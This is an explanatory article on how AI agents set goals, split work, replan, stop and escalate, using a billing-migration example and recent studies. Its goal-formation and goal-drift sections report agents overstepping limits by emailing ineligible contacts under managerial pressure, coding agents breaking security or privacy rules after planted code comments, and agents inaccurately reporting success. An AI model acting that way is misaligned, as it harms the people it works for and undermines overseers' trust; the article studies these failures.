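# Executive control in AI agents: forming goals, dividing work, stopping and escalating

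## What is executive control in an AI agent?

Executive control is how an AI agent decides what to pursue, how to divide the work, when to change approach, when to stop and when to ask someone else. The term comes from psychology, where executive functions are the abilities people use to plan, hold back a habit or switch between tasks. When language models only answered questions, users made nearly all of these decisions. An agent that works for hours, or directs other agents, has to make many of them itself.

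### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or query a database on its own. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that gives the model tools (a command line, a web search, a database connection), runs them on request and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model returns either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message without a tool call and control passes back to the user.

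That final message usually reports finished work, but Bolin notes that it can also be a follow-up question. The bare loop treats the two alike, since either way the tool calls have ended and the user has the next turn. The simplest agent therefore has no separate mechanism for stopping or asking for help, and does either only when the model writes the right sort of text.

The prompt is also the agent's working memory, and it grows with every cycle. Each model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a single call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. An agent on a long job may therefore choose its next step from a condensed account of its earlier work.

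A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's decisions, tool calls and results. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an AI travel agent can end a run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. The guide also notes that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. This matters for executive control because either one may be making the decision being tested.

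### The controller's decisions

Suppose a small firm tells an agent to move its billing records to a new database by Friday, with a $200 budget. The controller is the part of the system that makes the choices during the job. It may be the model, ordinary code or a mix of both.

The controller first has to settle on a goal, because an instruction like "Move the billing records" doesn't specify whether to include ten years of closed accounts or whether to keep the old database available afterwards. It also needs a completion criterion, which is the test that decides whether the agent has reached the goal. A reasonable criterion here would be that every invoice appears in the new database and each customer's total matches the total in the old database.

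The next step is decomposition, in which the controller splits the goal into subgoals and orders them: export the records, convert the date formats, load the records, compare the totals, and point the invoicing program at the new database. The agent can't compare the totals until it has loaded the records, but it can write the comparison script at any time. The controller either does each piece itself or delegates it to a subagent, a separate agent that does one piece of work and reports back. A controller that directs other agents is called an orchestrator.

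On Wednesday the load fails because the old system stored some customers twice. The controller could run the same command again. It could also replan, which means keeping the goal and replacing the plan, here by merging the duplicates first. But two of the duplicates show different balances, and the controller cannot compute which one the firm intends to collect. It needs to escalate, which means passing the decision to a person or, for other kinds of difficulty, to a more capable model. The controller may also abstain from a step, for instance by declining to delete the old records until the owner confirms.

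Last, the agent has to stop. Ideally, it stops because it has met its completion criterion. A stopping rule can also end the work before then, because the $200 has run out or Friday has come. An agent that stops on Friday with nine-tenths of the invoices moved has followed its stopping rule without meeting its completion criterion, and the owner needs to know both.

### Success minus cost

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, give these choices a compact mathematical form. At each step *t* the system is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which includes the history so far. The controller takes an action *a<sub>t</sub>* and receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, and the sequence of all of these is the trajectory τ. An orchestrator can act on the environment directly, delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. Its control policy π is the rule that maps the current state to the next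 action, and the best policy is the one that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{Success}(G)\} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{Cost}(\tau)\Big].$$

The term **1**{Success(*G*)} equals 1 if the agent reaches the user's goal *G* and 0 if it does not. Cost can count tokens, tool calls, delay or money. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over many runs, since an agent rarely does the same job the same way twice. The weight λ converts cost into the same units as success. If the firm sets λ at 0.002 per dollar, an extra $50 of spending subtracts 0.1, so the agent should spend the $50 only if that raises its chance of success by more than ten percentage points.

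Agents use enough tokens for λ to matter. *AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of about 4.17 million tokens for an agent's average coding task, against roughly 3,400 for a chat about code. Higher token use did not necessarily bring higher accuracy.

The formula fits the billing job imperfectly. It has no separate symbol for replanning, which appears as a different sequence of actions after a bad observation. It has none for escalation either, but the definition allows further actions, and asking the owner a question would be one, though it would delay the job and take up the owner's time. (Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator has even fewer actions available. It either delegates a piece of work to a subagent specified for that piece, or finishes.) The formula doesn't cover choosing the goal, because *G* is already fixed when the optimisation starts.

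It also scores every failure as 0. An agent that never touched the old database gets the same success score as one that left half the invoices in each system with nobody sure which copy is current. Any firm would much prefer the untouched database. A designer who wants the controller to avoid such damage has to include it in the cost or forbid certain actions outright. A fixed budget also has to be set as an explicit limit, because λ penalizes cost but doesn't cap it.

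A controller has to choose before it knows the outcome, so it compares options by expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose the agent can load the records with a quick script that costs $20 and has an 80% chance of working. If the script fails, the clean-up costs another $60, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.2 × 60 = $32. A slower, record-by-record method always works and costs $45. The script is the better choice, even though one run in five will cost $80.

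This comparison depends on the 80% estimate being well calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success, so if a calibrated controller rates a hundred such loads at 80%, about eighty of them will work. If only fifty work, the controller is overconfident, the true expected cost of the script is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = $50, and the slow method is cheaper. The two methods break even at a success rate of about 58%, so milder overconfidence, with a true rate of 70%, would not have changed this choice. Even perfect calibration doesn't show which loads will fail, since a controller can achieve it by giving 80% to every load if eighty out of a hundred succeed.

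Small failure rates also compound over a long job. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to stages that must all succeed. If each of the migration's five stages independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 59% of the time. If a controller checks each stage and repeats it once after a failure, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 95%. This assumes that the check catches every failure and that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Both assumptions are generous, but the example shows how much control can improve reliability without improving the agent's underlying skill.

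### The psychological origin of the term

The idea that a person can have skill without control is much older than computing. *Executive Functions and Conceptual Models*, a commentary on the history of the concept, treats the case of Phineas Gage as an important starting point. In 1848 an iron rod went through Gage's skull and destroyed much of the medial frontal lobe. Gage survived with basic cognitive abilities intact, but was much less able to plan and exercise self-control. Researchers long referred to such abilities as "frontal lobe functions". The review *Assessment Tools for Executive Function and Adaptive Function Following Brain Pathology* credits the neuropsychologist Muriel Lezak with the newer term "executive functions", which *Detection of Executive Performance Profiles Using the ENFEN Battery in Children* says Lezak first used in 1982. Lezak meant the capacities that let a person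 act independently and with a purpose. Adele Diamond later named three core executive functions, inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility, from which people build planning and problem-solving.

The model closest to an agent's controller is slightly older than the term. In *Attention to Action*, the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice (1980) distinguished willed from automatic control of behaviour. According to *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Norman wanted to explain slips of action, such as setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday and arriving at the office, while Shallice wanted to understand the sometimes bizarre behaviour of patients with frontal-lobe damage.

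Norman and Shallice proposed that behaviour has two levels of control. In familiar situations, learned sequences of action ("schemas") compete, and the one most strongly triggered by the circumstances runs without deliberate direction. They called this contention scheduling. A second, slower mechanism, the supervisory attentional system, steps in when the situation is new or dangerous, when something has gone wrong, or when a strong habit has to be overridden. It strengthens some schemas and weakens others. On the Saturday drive, the commute schema won because the supervisory system failed to suppress it.

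As a list of functions, this applies well to agents. Rerunning a load command after a dropped connection is routine, but recognising that the fifth identical failure has nothing to do with the connection is supervisory work, and an agent needs some way to do it. As in Gage's case, an agent could also write flawless database queries and still use up its whole budget on the wrong table.

The analogy does not show that brains and agents share a mechanism. Norman and Shallice's supervisor is a distinct system that biases a competition among schemas. The basic agent loop has no such division, because the same model, in the same kind of call, produces both the routine database command and the decision to abandon the plan. A developer can choose to add a second model as a supervisor, but the two models will typically communicate in text. Even in people, researchers still disagree about how closely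 executive functions are tied to the frontal lobes, because damage elsewhere can also impair them. Studies of patients may suggest what to test in an agent, but they are not evidence of how it will perform.

### Control in code, in a model, or in both

Unlike a brain, an agent has a designer who can choose where control sits. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The firm could use a workflow for its migration that exports, converts and loads the data, compares the totals, and emails the owner if they differ. This workflow would be cheap and predictable, and anyone who can read code could see what it will do. But it would get stuck on the duplicate customers on Wednesday unless the programmer had foreseen them and written a branch to handle them.

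A prompted model can improvise at that point. Its control policy consists of written instructions and the dispositions it learned in training, so nobody can tell in advance what it will do. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended tasks with a hard-to-predict number of steps, and warns that agents bring higher costs and errors that can compound. Developers can also train a controller for the job or compute its policy mathematically.

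Nearly every agent splits executive control between the model and ordinary code. Codex gives the model a tool for updating its plan and a prompt with instructions on when to ask the user for permission, so the model largely makes those decisions. The harness, which is ordinary code, controls when to condense the conversation. Developers also commonly set a maximum number of iterations, which stops the agent even if the model would continue.

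In a newer mixture, the model writes the code. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* announced a feature in which Claude writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. Anthropic's documentation describes the difference from ordinary delegation as "who holds the plan". When the model orchestrates turn by turn, every result enters its context window, whereas a script holds the loop, the branches and the intermediate results and returns only the final answer. A person can also read the script before it runs and reuse it later.

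The drawback is that the model exercises much of its judgement once, while writing the script. For example, Claude Code blocks these scripts from reading the clock, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls to subagents. A migration script therefore cannot check whether Friday has come. A subagent, the session that started the script or a person has to check instead.

People also kept some of the control in the largest effort so far. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly 10,000 agents running at once solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, using 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. The company said at a news conference that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin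 your career?*. The agents found the proof, but OpenAI's staff chose the problems and assigned competing versions of the question to separate groups. When about 100 agents solved a related problem after some 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that result to build on. Later the staff used Codex to gather the most useful findings from each group and passed them to the others.

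## Where do an agent's goals come from?

In the Navier–Stokes effort, people chose the problem the agents worked on. Most agents likewise start with an instruction from a person, but the instruction rarely contains everything the agent needs to know about the goal. An agent can also form a goal in response to an unexpected event, or invent one without being asked. Whatever the source, the controller then has to decide whether to commit to the goal, and has to keep track of it over hundreds of steps.

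### Interpreting an instruction

The instruction "Move the billing records to the new database by Friday, for at most $200" gives an action, a deadline and a budget. The controller has to get the rest of the goal elsewhere.

| Part of the goal | For the migration | Where the agent can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Every invoice is in the new database, including those of closed accounts | The request doesn't mention closed accounts, but the firm's record-keeping policy might |
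| Completion criterion | Each customer's total matches the old total | The agent has to write it |
| Constraint | Spend at most $200 and finish by Friday | The request |
| Constraint | Keep the old database readable | Probably only the owner knows |
| Preference | Interrupt invoicing as little as possible | The times at which staff usually issue invoices |

*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) distinguishes achievement goals, which a system discards once it has reached them, from maintenance goals, which it has to keep satisfying, such as a thermostat's temperature range. Loading the invoices is an achievement goal, while keeping the old database readable is a maintenance goal. An agent that treated the second as an achievement goal might check once that staff can read the old records, discard the goal, and later lock them out. A preference has no finishing point and only helps the agent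 choose among plans that satisfy everything else.

The agent can fill a gap by searching the firm's files, by asking the owner or by guessing. Guessing is quickest and often harmless, but later steps depend on the guess. If the agent assumes that the owner doesn't want the closed accounts, it will leave them out of both the load and the comparison of totals, so the totals will match and the agent will report success.

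In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested how an agent with a vague purpose behaves under pressure. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, had to email quarterly performance updates for a simulated Hong Kong asset management firm with 415 invented contact records. In one version, its standing instructions limited the audience to existing clients who were classed as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the other, they described its job only as helping with "client communications and quarterly reporting". A simulated manager then complained six times about the low numbers, without ever permitting a wider audience, and deflected any questions from the agent with replies such as "Use your judgement".

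The agent emailed people outside the intended audience in 4 of 15 runs when the instructions named that audience, and in 13 of 15 when the instructions were vague. In the worst run it emailed 220 people, of whom 14 were eligible. The emails were well written and their figures were correct, so a compliance officer who read them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one invented firm and one task. Voroshilov scored the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in advising on AI governance. Many of the breaches might not have happened if the manager had answered the agent's questions instead of deflecting them.

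The agent ignored different constraints depending on the records it searched. In one version, ignoring investor class would have raised the pool from 14 people to 94, and ignoring consent would have raised it to 140. The agent ignored investor class. In another version, ignoring investor class would have produced only 19 people, and the agent ignored consent in all fifteen runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever constraint adds the most people when ignored, regardless of its legal weight. The first version doesn't fit that conclusion well, because the agent would have gained more people by ignoring consent. It may have respected consent except when that left almost nobody to email.

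Repeating the purpose seemed to help. In a further test, Voroshilov restated the permitted audience on every turn and added a log and a check before each email. The agent still searched for ineligible people in 11 of 15 runs, but it never tried to email them, so the check never had to block an email.

### Forming a goal in response to events

Suppose the agent counts the invoices in the old database again on Thursday and finds 31 more than it exported on Tuesday. The owner's instruction didn't anticipate this. Researchers studied such situations well before language models, under the name goal-driven autonomy. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha presented an agent of this kind, ARTUE, in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*.

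The method depends on a planner that states what it expects to happen. As Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, set it out, the planner takes a model of the environment, the current state *s<sub>c</sub>* and a goal *g<sub>c</sub>*. It returns a sequence of actions and a matching sequence of expectations, each a condition that should hold after one action. While the plan runs, the controller does four things:

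1. It detects a discrepancy by comparing the new state *s<sub>c+1</sub>* with the expectation *x<sub>c</sub>*. The agent expected the same count as on Tuesday.
2. It generates an explanation. Staff may still be entering invoices in the old system, or a faulty script may be creating copies.
3. It formulates a goal that fits the explanation. If staff are still using the old system, the goal might be to copy every invoice created since Tuesday. If a script is at fault, copying them would make things worse.
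4. It manages the set of pending goals, which can mean adding, changing or deleting some, and picks the next one for the planner. Here the late invoices should come before the final comparison of totals.

An agent that only replans keeps the same goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) compared ARTUE, an agent that can also change its goal, with one that planned once in advance and one that replanned whenever events differed from what it expected. ARTUE did better than both in scenarios that required reasoning about objects it couldn't observe and in scenarios that offered opportunities outside its mission.

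ARTUE took its goals from rules that experts had written, so it had no good response to a situation that no rule covered. Powell and colleagues built a version that learned new rules by asking an expert. At the first signs of a storm, the agent listed the kinds of goal it understood, and the expert chose sheltering the ship. After several storms, the agent proposed a general rule for the expert to confirm. In tests with a program standing in for the expert, the agent reached 90% of the hand-written rules' performance after 5 practice runs of a submarine hunt and 15 of a scenario with a storm and an iceberg. When nobody criticised its mistakes, it could hold on to an early wrong assumption and fail badly.

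A language model can replace many of the hand-written rules. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes a component at the software company SAP that turns a stream of alerts, requests and scheduled jobs into tasks. For each event, a model receives the details and a list of the tasks already waiting. It either creates a new task or merges the event into an existing one, and sets a low, medium or high priority. Its instructions are to create a new task when in doubt. Ordinary code checks the decision, then ranks the tasks by priority, age and progress so that low-priority tasks don't wait forever. At set points between calls to other agents, the orchestrator can pause its current task for a more urgent one or take in newly merged information.

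Merging related events into one task helps because they often contain different parts of the relevant information. If a customer disputes an invoice on the same morning that the customer's totals fail to match, one task should cover both. In a simulation with 200 specialist agents, merging raised the share of expected content in the final answers from 34% to 57% for one orchestrator and from 35% to 56% for another. The wait for high-priority events fell from 107 to 56 seconds with the first orchestrator and from 305 to 79 seconds with the second.

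The simulated specialists replied faster than real ones would, so the waiting times are useful only for comparison. The scoring also ignored false or irrelevant additions to an answer, so it would miss some of the harm from merging unrelated events. The SAP component also has no separate step for explaining an event, although the explanation determined whether to copy the 31 late invoices or leave them alone.

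### Inventing a goal

An autotelic agent chooses its own goals and learns to reach them without external reward. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) describes how such an agent can build its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered every skill it can learn. To build this curriculum, the agent needs a way to pick its next goal.

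One rule is to pick goals of intermediate difficulty. But a survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that an agent may sometimes reach a goal by luck without being able to improve at it. Learning progress avoids the problem. In a simple version, the agent keeps a success rate *C* for each goal *g* and computes

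$$LP(g) = \left| C_{\text{recent}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g) \right|.$$

Imagine a robot that succeeds 98% of the time at lifting a cube, 50% at predicting a coin toss and 0% at juggling, and that these rates are steady. Its success rate at stacking two cubes has risen from 20% to 45%. If the robot chose the task with a success rate closest to 50%, it would predict coin tosses. Suppose it instead chooses the task with the most learning progress, measured as the change in success rate. Learning progress is 0.25 for stacking and 0 for everything else, so the robot practises stacking until its success rate levels off, then moves on to another task.

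Measuring progress this way takes repeated attempts at every goal, which is impractical when the agent can describe thousands of goals in words. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), the agent uses its own language model to predict progress from related goals. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, didn't calculate progress. Instead, GPT-4 proposed each next task based on the agent's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures. The prompt asked for tasks that would lead to as many diverse discoveries as possible, so people still supplied the overall aim. According to *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), the same is true of open-ended agents in general, which write their own immediate goals but always within limits that come from their prompt and software.

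Current models can keep setting their own goals for a long time. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen copies of a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The agents had no assigned task, only a description of themselves as curious and easily bored, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. The island held cubes, a rock, a ring and some high platforms. Every hour the island was reset and the agent's context was wiped, but the agent kept its own files. The agents climbed, built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and tested how far they could throw things, and one spent most of an hour spelling its name.

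Afterwards, these agents generally did better than inexperienced ones at four measurable goals, such as building a tall tower within a time limit. Cloos and colleagues traced the benefit to the notes. Deleting an entry about a technique hurt performance on the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief improved performance. What each agent learned depended on what it happened to try. Twelve of the thirteen recorded a way to combine jumping and moving. The thirteenth spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures and never stepped onto a raised platform.

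These results narrow a gap that *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes, in which current systems mostly react to prompts and lack the drives needed for open-ended exploration. They don't quite close it, because the curiosity came from the prompt.

### From desire to intention

An agent usually has more possible goals than it can pursue. The belief–desire–intention model, which computer scientists developed from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s, describes how some of them come to control its behaviour. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, such as the number of invoices in the old database. Desires are outcomes it has some reason to bring about, and they can conflict. The migration agent may have reason both to finish a day early and to check every invoice individually. An intention is a desire the agent has committed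 to.

*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) defines adopting a goal as shaping future behaviour in accordance with it. An agent that merely desires to check every invoice can still weigh that against finishing early. Once it commits to checking them, it works out how, reserves time and money for the work, and stops considering plans that would make it impossible. These commitments, or intentions, therefore have to be consistent with one another, whereas desires can conflict.

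Commitment can save many tokens. Suppose comparing the possible ways to migrate the records takes 30,000 tokens and the job takes 400 steps. An agent that repeated the comparison at every step would use 12 million tokens on it, while one that did so only at the start of each of the five stages would use 150,000. Commitment also lets others plan, since the owner can tell staff when to change over only if the agent won't switch methods overnight. But a committed agent may persist with a goal that has become impossible or pointless, so it needs some rule for reconsidering.

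The older systems often stored intentions in their own data structure, which a programmer could inspect. The basic language-model agent has only the text in its context window. Its commitment to an intention lasts as long as the text is there and the model continues to act on it.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal during a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated investment fund. Some agents had to maximise profit, and others had to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. No stock served both goals. The agents then received news articles and stakeholder emails that supported the other goal but contained no instruction to switch to it.

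The drift score measures how much the pressure lowers the share of the budget invested in stocks that match the goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and to ignore the other aim significantly reduced drift in every model.

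Newer models resist this kind of pressure better but can inherit drift from another model. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2025 in a similar simulation and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. In a further test, an older model, GPT-4o mini, drifted for 30 steps before a newer model took over for ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. The effect depends on the task, since most models recovered well in a simulated emergency room. Still, an orchestrator that hands a half-finished migration to another model would be wise to check the inherited work against the owner's original request.

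Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt specified that the goal applied to the fund's existing stocks as well as to new purchases.

An agent can also drift more readily in one direction than in the other. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and twelve requests per run, and planted comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth request, but it mostly followed the rule that favoured security over speed. Such drift is a risk even when it favours security, because anyone who can edit the code can write such comments. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, gave way to comments arguing against privacy.

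The right fix depends on how the agent lost the goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the intention is missing from later contexts, from binding drift, in which the intention is present but the model loses track of what it refers to. If the harness shortens the conversation and drops the rule about keeping the old database, restoring the rule should help. If the rule is still there but the agent has confused the two databases, repeating it won't help much, and the agent needs clearer names for the databases.

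A change of goal is not always a failure. A fund manager who received angry emails from investors might reasonably change course, and the migration agent was right to add the late invoices to its work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no agreed criterion that separates acceptable adaptation from drift. The experiments avoid this problem by stating the correct goal explicitly and giving the agent only two options, but few real jobs are set up that way.

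### How much initiative should an agent take?

An agent that pursues only what its user asks for leaves the user a lot of work. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, measures how much of that work an agent takes over. Its 100 tasks belong to five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each work through 20 sessions. Each task starts with a short request that leaves out some requirements, called hidden intents, such as a file-naming convention from a previous session. The agent can find these in earlier sessions or files, or by asking. If it neither meets a requirement nor asks about it, the simulated user eventually states it.

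The proactivity score is the share of hidden intents that the agent met unprompted or asked about:

$$\text{Proactivity} = \frac{N_{\text{met}} + N_{\text{asked}}}{N_{\text{all}}}.$$

A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items that the work satisfied. Across nine models, proactivity ranged from 43.1% to 67.0% and completeness from 52.1% to 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity but the median completeness, 61.6%, so it could do the work once the user had explained everything. The gap was widest in legal handoffs, where completeness averaged 84.1% and proactivity 38.1%. Agents could often draft the document but left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work. When the researchers removed earlier related sessions, proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average and completeness by 2.5, so much of the agents' initiative depended on knowing the user's history.

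GPT-5.4 simulated the users and graded the open-ended work, and it also earned the highest proactivity score. This overlap could have biased the ranking, although audits disagreed with its judgements in fewer than 4% of cases. A bigger limitation is that the proactivity score doesn't penalize extra work the user didn't want, so it leaves out much of the downside of initiative.

The case for initiative is strongest when the agent is the first to notice a problem. If it notices the 31 late invoices at two in the morning and does nothing because its instructions cover only Tuesday's export, the firm opens on Friday with incomplete books. Klenk and colleagues objected that agents with fixed goals cannot recognise when those goals should change.

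On the other hand, the user bears the consequences and knows things that no file contains. Voroshilov's agent had a vague purpose and a manager who wanted bigger numbers, and it often delivered them in ways that exposed the firm to legal risk. Saebo and colleagues' experiments with planted comments show that an agent can also take cues from people with no authority over it. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drifting from their goals may also be harder to correct.

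An agent can propose a goal without having the authority to adopt it, so the two sides are closer than they look. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), the human owns the goal at every level of autonomy, while more autonomous agents take over splitting it up and, at higher levels, interpreting it. Dhanyamraju and colleagues let their orchestrator create and schedule tasks, but make specialist agents that have the relevant approval rules responsible for the safety of consequential actions.

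For the migration, the agent could safely form goals that only gather information, such as counting the invoices again or listing the customers whose totals disagree. Copying the 31 late invoices changes the new database, but the instruction to "move the billing records" plausibly covers it. Locking staff out of the old system would also solve the problem by preventing more invoices from arriving, but the agent should get the owner's agreement first.

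## How is a goal split into subgoals?

After choosing a goal, the controller has to split it into steps that the controller or a subagent can carry out. Planning researchers developed precise ways to do this long before language models, and current agent systems reuse much of that work.

### Hierarchical task networks

Many planning programs of the 1970s and 1980s used hierarchical task networks (HTNs), which Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, defined formally. A primitive task is an action the agent can execute directly, such as running the export command. A compound task, such as "copy the records", is too big for that. A method describes one way to accomplish a compound task, as a smaller network of tasks with constraints. A constraint can put two tasks in order, or require that some fact hold before, after or between them. The planner starts with the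 whole job and proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a compound task in the network and a method for that task.
2. It replaces the task with the method's subtasks and adds the method's constraints.
3. It repeats this until only primitive tasks remain.
4. It looks for an order of those tasks that satisfies every constraint.

For the migration, the result might be:

- Move the billing records
  - Write the comparison script
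  - Copy the records
    - Export them
    - Convert the date formats
    - Load them
  - Compare the totals
  - Point the invoicing program at the new database

The constraint that the old database stay readable applies to the whole job. Another constraint puts "compare the totals" after "copy the records". When the planner expands the copying into three steps, this ordering still applies, so the comparison has to wait for the last step. The way tasks are grouped therefore affects when they can start. If writing the script were part of a larger task called "verify the copy", and that task had to follow the copying, nobody could start on the script until the copying had finished.

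Methods also limit how the agent may reach a goal. An older style of planner accepts any sequence of actions that ends in the desired state. If the desired state is "every customer's total matches", deleting the mismatched customers from both databases would achieve it. An HTN planner considers only plans built from its methods, so it would never propose the deletion unless someone had written a method that included it. Erol and colleagues give the milder example of a traveller without a driving licence. A planner could have the traveller learn to drive, but whoever writes the methods can rule that out.

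Compound tasks can also describe work that a final state doesn't capture. A round trip to New York ends where it began, so a planner that checked only the final state could meet the goal by doing nothing. A rehearsal in which the firm restores a backup and then puts everything back also ends where it began.

This expressiveness makes planning harder. Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether an HTN problem has a solution if methods can lead back to the same task and the order of tasks can be left open. Ruling out either feature makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take an impractical amount of computation.

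An HTN planner also has the same weakness as a prewritten workflow: an expert has to foresee each situation and write a method for it. A language model can write a missing method, but there is no longer a guarantee that the method is acceptable, because it didn't come from the library. A separate safeguard is then needed to stop the model if, for example, it proposes deleting the mismatched customers.

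### Options: subgoals with their own stopping rules

An HTN defines which tasks make up a job, but it doesn't describe what should happen if a task drags on. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state, has a unit of work that includes this. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call it an option and define it by three components:

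- The initiation set *I* contains the states in which the option can start.
- The policy π chooses actions while the option runs.
- The termination condition β gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

For example, an option for docking a robot with its battery charger can start whenever the charger is in sight. It ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, so the termination condition covers both success and a situation that the policy can't handle.

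"Load the records" could be an option too. It can start once the converted file and the new tables exist. Its policy sends the invoices in batches and retries after a dropped connection. It ends when every invoice is in the new database, when the database rejects a batch for a reason other than a dropped connection, or after two hours. A database with half the invoices in it looks the same after ten minutes as after two hours, so Sutton and colleagues extend the definition slightly to let the termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

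Options can make planning much faster, but only when their subgoals lie on the way to the goal. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms in which each move had a one-in-three chance of going in the wrong direction. A standard planning algorithm worked backwards from the goal, which was a doorway, estimating the value of each position. With single moves, accurate values spread outwards by one cell per round. With options for walking to a room's doorways, accurate values reached every cell in two rounds. When the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it, and the planner needed the single moves as well.

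An agent can also stop an option early. At each step it can compare the expected value of continuing with that of stopping and choosing again, and switch if the second is higher. Sutton and colleagues proved that this never does worse than running each option to its end, if the value estimates are right. A language-model agent rarely has such estimates, but a developer can still give every piece of work a start condition, an end condition and a time limit.

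### Planning everything first or splitting after a failure

The simplest way to split up a job with a language model is to ask the model for a complete list of steps and then carry them out. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), this works well when the environment is predictable enough for the original plan to remain valid. It works less well as uncertainty grows, and the field has moved towards mixing planning with execution.

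*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and splits a task only after an attempt at it has failed. Its controller, which is ordinary code, first gives the whole task to an executor, a model that acts in the environment and then reports "task completed" or "task failed". If the executor reports failure, a planner model splits the task into steps, typically three to five, and the controller handles each step the same way, down to a fixed depth. The planner joins steps with AND if all must succeed and with OR if one is enough. For example, the migration agent could get the old records from the export tool OR from last night's backup.

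Using GPT-3.5, ADaPT completed 44% of tasks in a simulated online shop and 52% in a crafting game. An agent that planned everything first completed 17% and 27%. ReAct, the basic loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, completed 32% and 19%, so in the shop a fixed plan was worse than no separate plan. Extra attempts don't explain ADaPT's lead, since retrying the task with ReAct scored 30% and 15%.

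The method depends on the executor's own report of success. Prasad and colleagues found that these reports closely matched the true results in their environments, but a subagent that wrongly reported a complete load would get no further help. Failure also has to do little harm. A failed search for a mug wastes some time, whereas a failed attempt to move all the billing records at once could leave half of them in the new database. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) criticizes fixed plans because their level of detail doesn't adapt to the task, and splitting on failure because it takes repeated trial and error. It proposes training a model to choose a suitable level of detail at the start.

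Frequent replanning has its own problems. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested web agents that followed a fixed plan and others that wrote a new one at every step. They used 158 tasks that agents without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts. The agents that kept replanning often repeated actions, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as finished too early.

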